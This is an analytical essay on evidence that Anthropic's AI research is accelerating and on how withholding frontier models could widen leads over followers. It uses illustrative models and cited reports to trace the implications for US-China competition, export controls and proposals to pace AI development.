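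METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

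The result depends heavily on the method of analysis. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's older models may have scored lower than they should have, which would make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models more for benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low for Anthropic. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure of about 1.3 or 3. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so the pace on messier work could be quite different.

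Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks competitors could learn something valuable from how it uses AI in research, even without access to the models. If it's right, withholding these methods could affect followers as much as withholding the models.

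The public would have had trouble seeing the acceleration from released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that one could previously explain the released models' scores as a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the underlying pace. The scores of newer internal models make that explanation much less plausible. Even people who follow the subject closely had expected less acceleration. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

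Anthropic's public statements had also been more cautious than its private estimates. Its public report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw the private version and calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

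Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in, so it had some reason to welcome a finding of rapid progress. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive was asking the industry to slow down during the same period, and that METR accepts no payment for such work. The redactions are a bigger problem than bias, because outsiders can only partly check the scores and can hardly check METR's explanation for them.

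### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Cotra calculated how much help from AI it would require, given that ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. She thinks AI may now be multiplying Anthropic researchers' labour by about ten. Staff informally estimated a factor of 12.

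A tenfold increase in labour in this sense is worth more than hiring ten times as many people, because members of a large team get in each other's way and wait for each other's results. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Her estimate is rough, and staff may overrate a tool they use all day. But her estimate explains how people inside Anthropic can feel much faster while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

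Tadepalli thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, the company has good reason to give them K times as many chips for experiments. Software progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, with labour contributing 55% of the growth and chips 45%. Applying labour's share to METR's figure of 80% leaves AI responsible for 0.55 × 80% = 44% of the acceleration. Tadepalli's argument is about the chips researchers use for experiments, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't rebut it.

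His figure assumes that Anthropic was able to increase experimental compute in step with its researchers' productivity. That may not be true, because the company blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. If chips were too expensive to add at that rate, AI contributed more than his figure implies. Nobody outside the company can settle this without the redacted data.

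Withholding its best model protects the part of Anthropic's research speedup that comes from AI, because followers with an equally good model could get the same gain. Followers would still lack the part that comes from extra chips even if Anthropic sold them the model, because they would have too few chips to test the ideas it produced.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

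Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, seemed to take a different view a few weeks later. In an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI began to help much more during the autumn, or if he meant that AI let the company release models more often without changing the long-run trend. But the October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it came from measurements and he was giving an opinion.

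Google's result also makes it harder to treat Anthropic's as typical. The companies use different indices, and Anthropic may have adopted AI for research earlier or more thoroughly. If so, the gaps between American companies could also grow. Chinese followers would then depend even more on whether the fastest company sold its models, since its slower rivals' releases would be further behind its own.

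### Why a fixed delay matters more as research accelerates

When a leader's models improve faster, the same release delay leaves outsiders further behind in capability. Suppose a leader releases each model three months after first using it. If its models improve by 15 ECI points a year, the delay puts outsiders 3.75 points behind its staff. At 30 points a year, the gap is 7.5 points.

The effect on research can be larger still. If uplift doubled every six months, a model three months old would always provide about 71% of the newest model's uplift. The forecast in *Model access for third parties*, which comes from the AI Futures model, has uplift growing faster than exponentially, so a model of that age is worth less and less by comparison. It projects these uplifts in software research:

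| Date | Newest internal model | Model three months older | Model six months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

The post marks its June 2028 figures for older models as uncertain. In that month, the newest model provides less than twice the uplift of a model six months older. The ratio rises to about 25 by February 2029 and about 190 by May.

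The post leaves competing developers out of its analysis because they have models of their own. But its table can be applied to them if the last column is treated as a follower whose own best model is six months behind the leader's. In February 2029 that model would multiply the follower's research speed by 3.3. If the leader sold a model three months after first using it, and let customers use it for AI research, the follower could multiply its speed by nine instead. By then a follower might gain more from using a released model to do research than from training its own models on the released model's outputs.

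The post is from June 2026, before METR's assessment, and newer evidence suggests the table's dates could be too late. Cotra thinks software progress at Anthropic may already be two to three times as fast as it would be without AI. If she is right and the table measures the same thing, then in late 2026 Anthropic reached roughly the level projected for June 2028. She says naively extrapolating from METR's findings would put superintelligence less than a year away, much sooner than the *AI 2027* team had projected.

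Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such forecasts greatly overestimate the pace of progress. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares predicted "task horizons" with data from inside OpenAI and Google. A task horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by factors of more than 100.

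That is a serious problem for forecasts that assume AI will soon run long research projects alone. It's less of a problem for METR's estimate of the current pace, because a company can speed up a lot by having AI do very many short tasks. But METR's public evidence also comes mainly from benchmarks, which Naam's comparison shows can badly exaggerate ability at real work. So the doubling is more believable as a description of Anthropic's scores than as a basis for predicting an 84-fold uplift.

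### What a faster leader does to the gap

The illustrative model of two followers can include a faster leader. As before, both followers start five points behind a leader that gains 15 points a year. Homegrown progress adds 10 points a year for the self-reliant follower and 3 for the dependent one. The table shows the true gap after two years, in points and in months at the leader's pace at that time.

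| Leader's pace and policy | Self-reliant follower | Dependent follower |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace, releases promptly | 5 points (4 months) | 5 points (4 months) |
| Old pace, withholds | 14 points (11 months) | 26 points (21 months) |
| Double pace, releases promptly | 18 points (7 months) | 11 points (4 months) |
| Double pace, withholds | 44 points (18 months) | 56 points (22 months) |
| Double pace, withholds, and the follower's homegrown progress rises by half | 34 points (14 months) | 53 points (21 months) |

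If a leader doubles its pace but keeps releasing its models, its lead over a follower that depends on those releases more than doubles in points but hardly changes in months, because better releases give the follower more to learn from. A self-reliant follower falls further behind in this case because it learns from releases more slowly. The dependent follower falls further behind in months when the leader both speeds up and withholds its models.

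When the leader withholds its models, doubling its pace adds 30 points to either gap. Measured in months, the dependent follower's gap grows only from 21 to about 22, but each of those months now represents twice as much progress by the leader.

The result depends on the size of the leader's speed-up, which METR's estimate leaves uncertain. If the leader became only 1.4 times as fast and withheld its models, the gaps after two years would be about 26 and 38 points instead of 44 and 56. If its speed-up kept growing, as in the AI Futures projection, the gaps would be larger than 44 and 56 points.

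On SCSP's figures, the public ECI gap between America and China fell from about 9 points in November 2025 to 5 in July 2026, even though METR's doubling covers the year from October 2025. Part of the reason is that Anthropic's acceleration was clearest in unreleased models, which the public gap excludes. Followers must have sped up as well, or the public gap would probably have grown. They may have distilled more, used more chips or got more help from AI.

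### Followers with their own AI researchers

Followers can set up the same process with their own models. K3 already did most of the work on Moonshot's kernels, and when a company publishes its model's weights, other followers can use the model privately for research. Public American models can help too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research. Anthropic's filter stops Fable 5 from helping with much of this work, but some sellers have no such filter, and engineers can use almost any good coding model for the routine parts.

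Judging by the OpenAI figures, a somewhat older model would probably still have been fairly useful in 2026. If a follower's best model in October was as good as OpenAI's in March, it could finish 23% of tasks that take two to four hours. On the simple assumption that finished tasks take no time and others take as long as before, the follower would work 1.3 times as fast and OpenAI 1.85 times as fast. OpenAI's advantage from AI, about 1.4-fold, would be considerable but hardly decisive. Followers could narrow it by splitting long projects into tasks short enough for their models.

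Keeping up gets harder as models become able to finish whole projects. Suppose the leader's model can do 95% of the work, the follower's can do 80%, and only the remaining human work takes time. The leader would then work 20 times as fast as before and the follower 5 times as fast. The follower would have four times as much human work left as the leader, whereas a similar lag used to slow it only a little on each task. Compute and training time would keep both companies well below those speeds, but they would limit a follower with fewer chips at least as much as the leader.

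The last row of the table shows that a modest speed-up does little for a follower that depends on releases. Raising homegrown progress by half adds 5 points a year for the self-reliant follower but only 1.5 for the dependent one. To keep pace with a secretive leader that gains 30 points a year, the self-reliant follower would have to triple its homegrown progress and the dependent follower would have to increase it tenfold. Both would need a larger research speed-up than the leader's, and they would have to achieve it with weaker models.

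They might not have to keep it up for long if ideas become harder to find. The leader faces this problem first because it has to find new improvements, while followers can still work on ones the leader found earlier. If the leader's pace doubled for only one year and then returned to normal, the gaps after two years of secrecy would be about 29 points for the self-reliant follower and 41 for the dependent one. The gaps would still be growing, but no faster than without AI.

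Cotra explains that the slowdown might come because hiring can't accelerate much, so AI has to provide more and more labour each year to maintain a faster pace. Before AI contributed much, companies offset the growing difficulty of research by hiring enough people and buying enough chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement, and a year is a short time to test it.

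### The chips that run the research

The leader's greatest advantage may be the number of AI researchers it can run. Epoch AI notes that companies with more compute can put more copies of the best models to work on their own research. In April, Epoch AI thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected it to become so within a few years. METR's findings suggest that this has happened sooner, at least at Anthropic.

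In Tadepalli's formula, chips matter more as AI takes over research. Suppose a leader and a follower have equally good human researchers and no AI assistance, but the leader has ten times as many chips for experiments. The leader's software progresses 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times as fast. Now suppose AI does all the research and both companies have equally good models. The leader can run ten times as many AI researchers and experiments, so its software progresses 10^0.55 × 10^0.45 = 10 times as fast.

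The real advantage would probably be smaller, because ten thousand copies of a model are likely to duplicate some of each other's work and the leader would be looking for harder ideas. Epoch AI also notes that a chip shortage pushes followers to try risky methods that save a lot of compute, while a leader may hesitate to gamble a much larger training run on them. If a few of these methods worked, they could make up for many missing chips. But some important methods, including the Transformer, save more compute at larger scales, so they help the leader most.

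Withholding a model adds to this advantage by freeing chips that would have served customers. A follower can do the same, but it has fewer chips to shift to research. It can buy or rent more if export rules and its budget allow, and it can reduce the computing power its models need. Stealing the leader's weights would give it an equally capable AI researcher, but with a tenth of the chips it could run only about a tenth as many copies.

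## How a hidden lead would change competition between states

If withholding works, a country whose developers follow the leader loses a source of capability and its best way of seeing how far behind it is. In 2026 the country most affected is China, which has already begun to restrict exports of its own AI and to talk to the United States about AI risks. Both governments' next steps depend partly on how much of China's progress is homegrown, because that determines whether the United States could slow down alone without being overtaken.

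### Losing sight of the leader

Chinese engineers can easily measure a released model by buying access to it, running their own tests and comparing the results with those of their own models. If the model is withheld, they have to rely on leaks, whatever the company publishes, and satellite images of data centres. The images give a rough idea of how much computing power the company has, but not what it uses the power for.

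Suppose American companies have released no new models for a year. If they kept improving at the old pace of 15 ECI points a year, their best internal model is 15 points better than their last released one. If they doubled that pace by using AI for research, the gap is 30 points. If they stopped because they couldn't control what they had built, the gap is zero. Chinese officials would see the same models on sale in all three cases. If they considered the cases equally likely, their average estimate would be 15 points, but an official responsible for national defence would probably prepare for 30.

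A leader that slows down on purpose also has this problem. It wants rivals to believe it has slowed down, since they might then do the same, but a company that has paused looks much like one that is racing in secret. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes a partial remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they could check whether a company was keeping its commitments. This might reassure American regulators and competitors, but it would reassure the Chinese government only if that government trusted evaluators working inside American companies.

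### How China has responded so far

The best-documented response is that China has started to hold back its own technology. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from 8 July, describes a month of meetings between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. In the meetings, led by the Ministry of Commerce, they discussed limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two of the report's three sources said the limits could cover open models as well as closed ones, though perhaps only future models. One said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law.

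Claude Mythos Preview was part of the background to these talks. Two sources told Reuters that the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos to exploit flaws in Chinese software. But China also has broader reasons for keeping its AI at home. In April it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, and that order had nothing to do with access to American models.

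On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls narrower than the ideas discussed in the summer. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict 26 others. Twenty-three of the 40 involve AI. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical information systems or core government work.

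The draft would also regulate deploying models overseas if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public. Foreign customers could therefore keep using Chinese models over the internet, but might find it harder to get new ones to run themselves. Companies have had to register certain transfers in advance since the day the draft came out (EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026)). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country, so the draft is weak evidence that China is retaliating for American withholding.

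If China's best models became closed, American developers would lose a source of free ideas, and American researchers could no longer study the weights. Each country would then have to guess how good the other's internal models were.

There is also good evidence that China wants to talk. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The next round of the dialogue is set for November. The channel could be useful if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers, but it doesn't require either country to reveal anything about its internal models. IFP, an American think tank, wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, along with preparations for verifying that both sides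 follow them.

China's other possible responses are harder to connect to withholding. China was already trying to get more computing power before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. But the model gave Chinese developers a target. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, said that China needed to develop its own Mythos.

Espionage would become more valuable if leading developers released fewer models, although the American accusations against Moonshot and operators linked to Alibaba involved distillation and chips, not stolen weights. Stolen weights would give China the withheld model, while a stolen page of internal test scores would show it how far behind it was. The scores would be much easier to steal, and they might calm Chinese officials who had imagined a larger gap.

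Sabotage is publicly known mainly as a policy idea, and Americans have proposed it too. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that a secure American project should be tied from the start to counterintelligence operations that disrupt adversaries' similar projects. A Chinese official who read that would have another reason to assume the worst about a secret American laboratory.

### Could America slow everyone down?

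In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Many people assumed that using such tools would require an agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as writing that "to survive, we must coordinate".

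*America First*, a Substack post from the same summer, asks whether the United States could slow down alone. It points out that people who fear China would overtake a slower America sometimes also claim that Chinese models advance by copying American ones. If Chinese progress depends that heavily on American releases, slowing the American frontier would slow China as well. America could then gain time for safety research and keep most of its lead without waiting for a treaty.

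The post calls this speculation, and much of its evidence comes from social media. For example, it cites Gavin Leech's guesses about Kimi K3, but he attributed only 15% of the model's outsized gains to distillation. If the same were true of Chinese progress in general, China would keep most of its speed without the outputs of American models.

*America First* also suggests that American companies could slow the release of new capabilities without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. This would preserve their lead more reliably because it would hold back followers, but the most capable AI in the world would keep improving as fast as before. Safety researchers gain extra time only if development slows too.

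The illustrative model of two followers can separate the effects of the two policies. As before, both followers start five points behind. The leader either keeps its old pace of 15 points a year or slows to 8, and either releases its models promptly or releases nothing. The table shows how many points each developer gains in two years.

| Leader's policy | Leader | Self-reliant follower | Dependent follower |
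|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace, releases promptly | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Old pace, releases nothing | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Slower pace, releases promptly | 16 | 22.5 | 19 |
| Slower pace, releases nothing | 16 | 21 | 9 |

*America First* is right that the leader gives up little by pacing against the dependent follower, even if it keeps releasing its models. But if the leader does this against the self-reliant follower, it is overtaken after about 15 months. If the leader slows down and also withholds its models, the self-reliant follower takes two years to draw level, and the dependent one is then 12 points behind. The argument for pacing alone therefore depends on evidence that Chinese developers make little progress of their own, and the steady public gap isn't such evidence.

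*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's position that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, a limit meant to reduce the risk of being overtaken. Amodei also thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

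Whether the lead is long enough depends partly on what the leader releases. Suppose its best internal model is 10 points ahead of the follower, or eight months at the old pace, and its best released model is 5 points ahead. The leader then stops all development:

| | Self-reliant follower catches up in | Dependent follower catches up in |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps its internal model secret | 11 months | 28 months |
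| Leader releases its internal model as it stops | 8 months | 11 months |

An eight-month lead over a dependent follower could give the leader the two years that Amodei hopes for, but only if the leader withheld its best model throughout. A government planning a pause therefore has a reason to favour secrecy, even though secrecy makes it harder for other countries to believe that the pause is real.

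Export controls could also buy time by slowing China's homegrown progress. If they halved the self-reliant follower's homegrown progress, it would need 20 months to match the secret model instead of 11. Amodei wants to keep tight controls on chips, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills he supports for restraining China. But his plan also needs China's eventual cooperation, and the controls make that harder to get. China's commerce ministry called his first essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted both to cooperate with China and to widen America's lead over it.

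Some Americans object for the opposite reason, as in Leavy's (2026) September article, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. How much a slowdown would help China depends on its size. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete safety rules under discussion would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. Rules with so small an effect would hardly change the gap, whether or not China's progress was homegrown.

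Anthropic's first steps are also too small to test the argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a much better model to improve future ones. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait and, according to Parekh, is also delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

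Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). His central forecasts have wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every model improvement | About 2 months |
| 14 days' wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks |

He expects the six-week delay in pre-training to push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. All these delays are much shorter than the average lag of Chinese models, which is seven months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismisses the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate.

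If the company sold the model during a waiting period, American law would stop its own researchers from using the model to build a successor, but a Chinese follower could start at once unless filters like those on Fable 5 blocked the work.

Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. He therefore wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The plan requires China to be able to tell that America has paused, so the companies would have to show Chinese officials much more than they show anyone now. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

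### Is a hidden lead stable?

Anthropic has argued that a large lead is safer than a close race. It hopes that democracies will have a "commanding lead" by 2028 and so avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race" with China. A leader with time to spare can test its models carefully, and a rival that is far behind may see little point in sacrificing safety to win.

Bauschard objects that a large American lead could convince China that it must act soon or lose its chance. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent.

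*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on that fear. It expects states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving one country lasting dominance. They might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and eventually strike data centres. Since every state knows this, the threat should deter them all from seeking dominance. The paper calls the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

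This kind of deterrence requires states to recognise a dangerous project. If the leading models are hidden, China could attack an American laboratory that had paused, or fail to notice one that was about to build superintelligence. Fear of missing such a laboratory makes a mistaken attack more likely.

Secrecy might also calm a rivalry, because governments react to what they can see. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that the American lead seemed to shrink from months to weeks when new Chinese models appeared in July, which surprised many in Washington. The White House publicly accused Moonshot within a week of K3's launch. If developers improved their models quietly, there would be fewer launches to cause alarm and less pressure on politicians to respond.

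That only works if the models' existence stays secret, which it didn't in 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Chinese officials learned of a large advance that they had no way to test. In November, the press reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had much stronger models in house. Rivals knew that these models existed but not how good they were, which gave them the strongest reason to plan for the worst.

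A lead that stays secret can still cause trouble later. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a big jump in what the public can use is dangerous because society has had no chance to prepare. A foreign government would face the same jump with less warning and more reason to see it as a threat. The post acknowledges that a large gap between internal and public models can give defenders time to fix software before attackers have similar tools. This is less reassuring between states, because a model that finds flaws in American software for companies to fix can also find flaws in Chinese software.

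On this evidence, a hidden lead is probably less stable than a visible one of the same size. If the leader published its internal models' test scores, much as Charnock and colleagues propose, China would no longer have to guess whether the difference was zero or 30 points.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no developer near the frontier and rely on models that American and Chinese companies release. In June, the American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off allies along with everyone else, showing these countries how quickly they could lose access.

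These countries could manage without the leaders' best models for everyday work for some time, partly because nobody can take back open weights they have already downloaded. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. One investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests.

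Security is a more serious problem. K3's poor results in the British and American institutes' tests suggest that a country relying on open models has much weaker tools for finding flaws in its own software than a foreign attacker might have. The gap would grow if American companies withheld their next models and China restricted new weights.

Such a country could ask to become one of the leader's trusted partners, but in early July Mythos was available only to certain American organisations. It could also buy access to Chinese models, since the October draft does not restrict APIs. If American leaders stopped selling their best models, Chinese companies would have less competition for these customers. Beijing would also gain some influence over countries that came to depend on Chinese models, because it could cut off API access as abruptly as Washington cut off Fable 5.

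China may also keep its strongest models for itself. At a meeting in May, Chinese legal experts proposed simple registration for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive frontier models. Under rules like these, a country without its own frontier developer could rely only on the weights it had already downloaded and the chips it had to run them.
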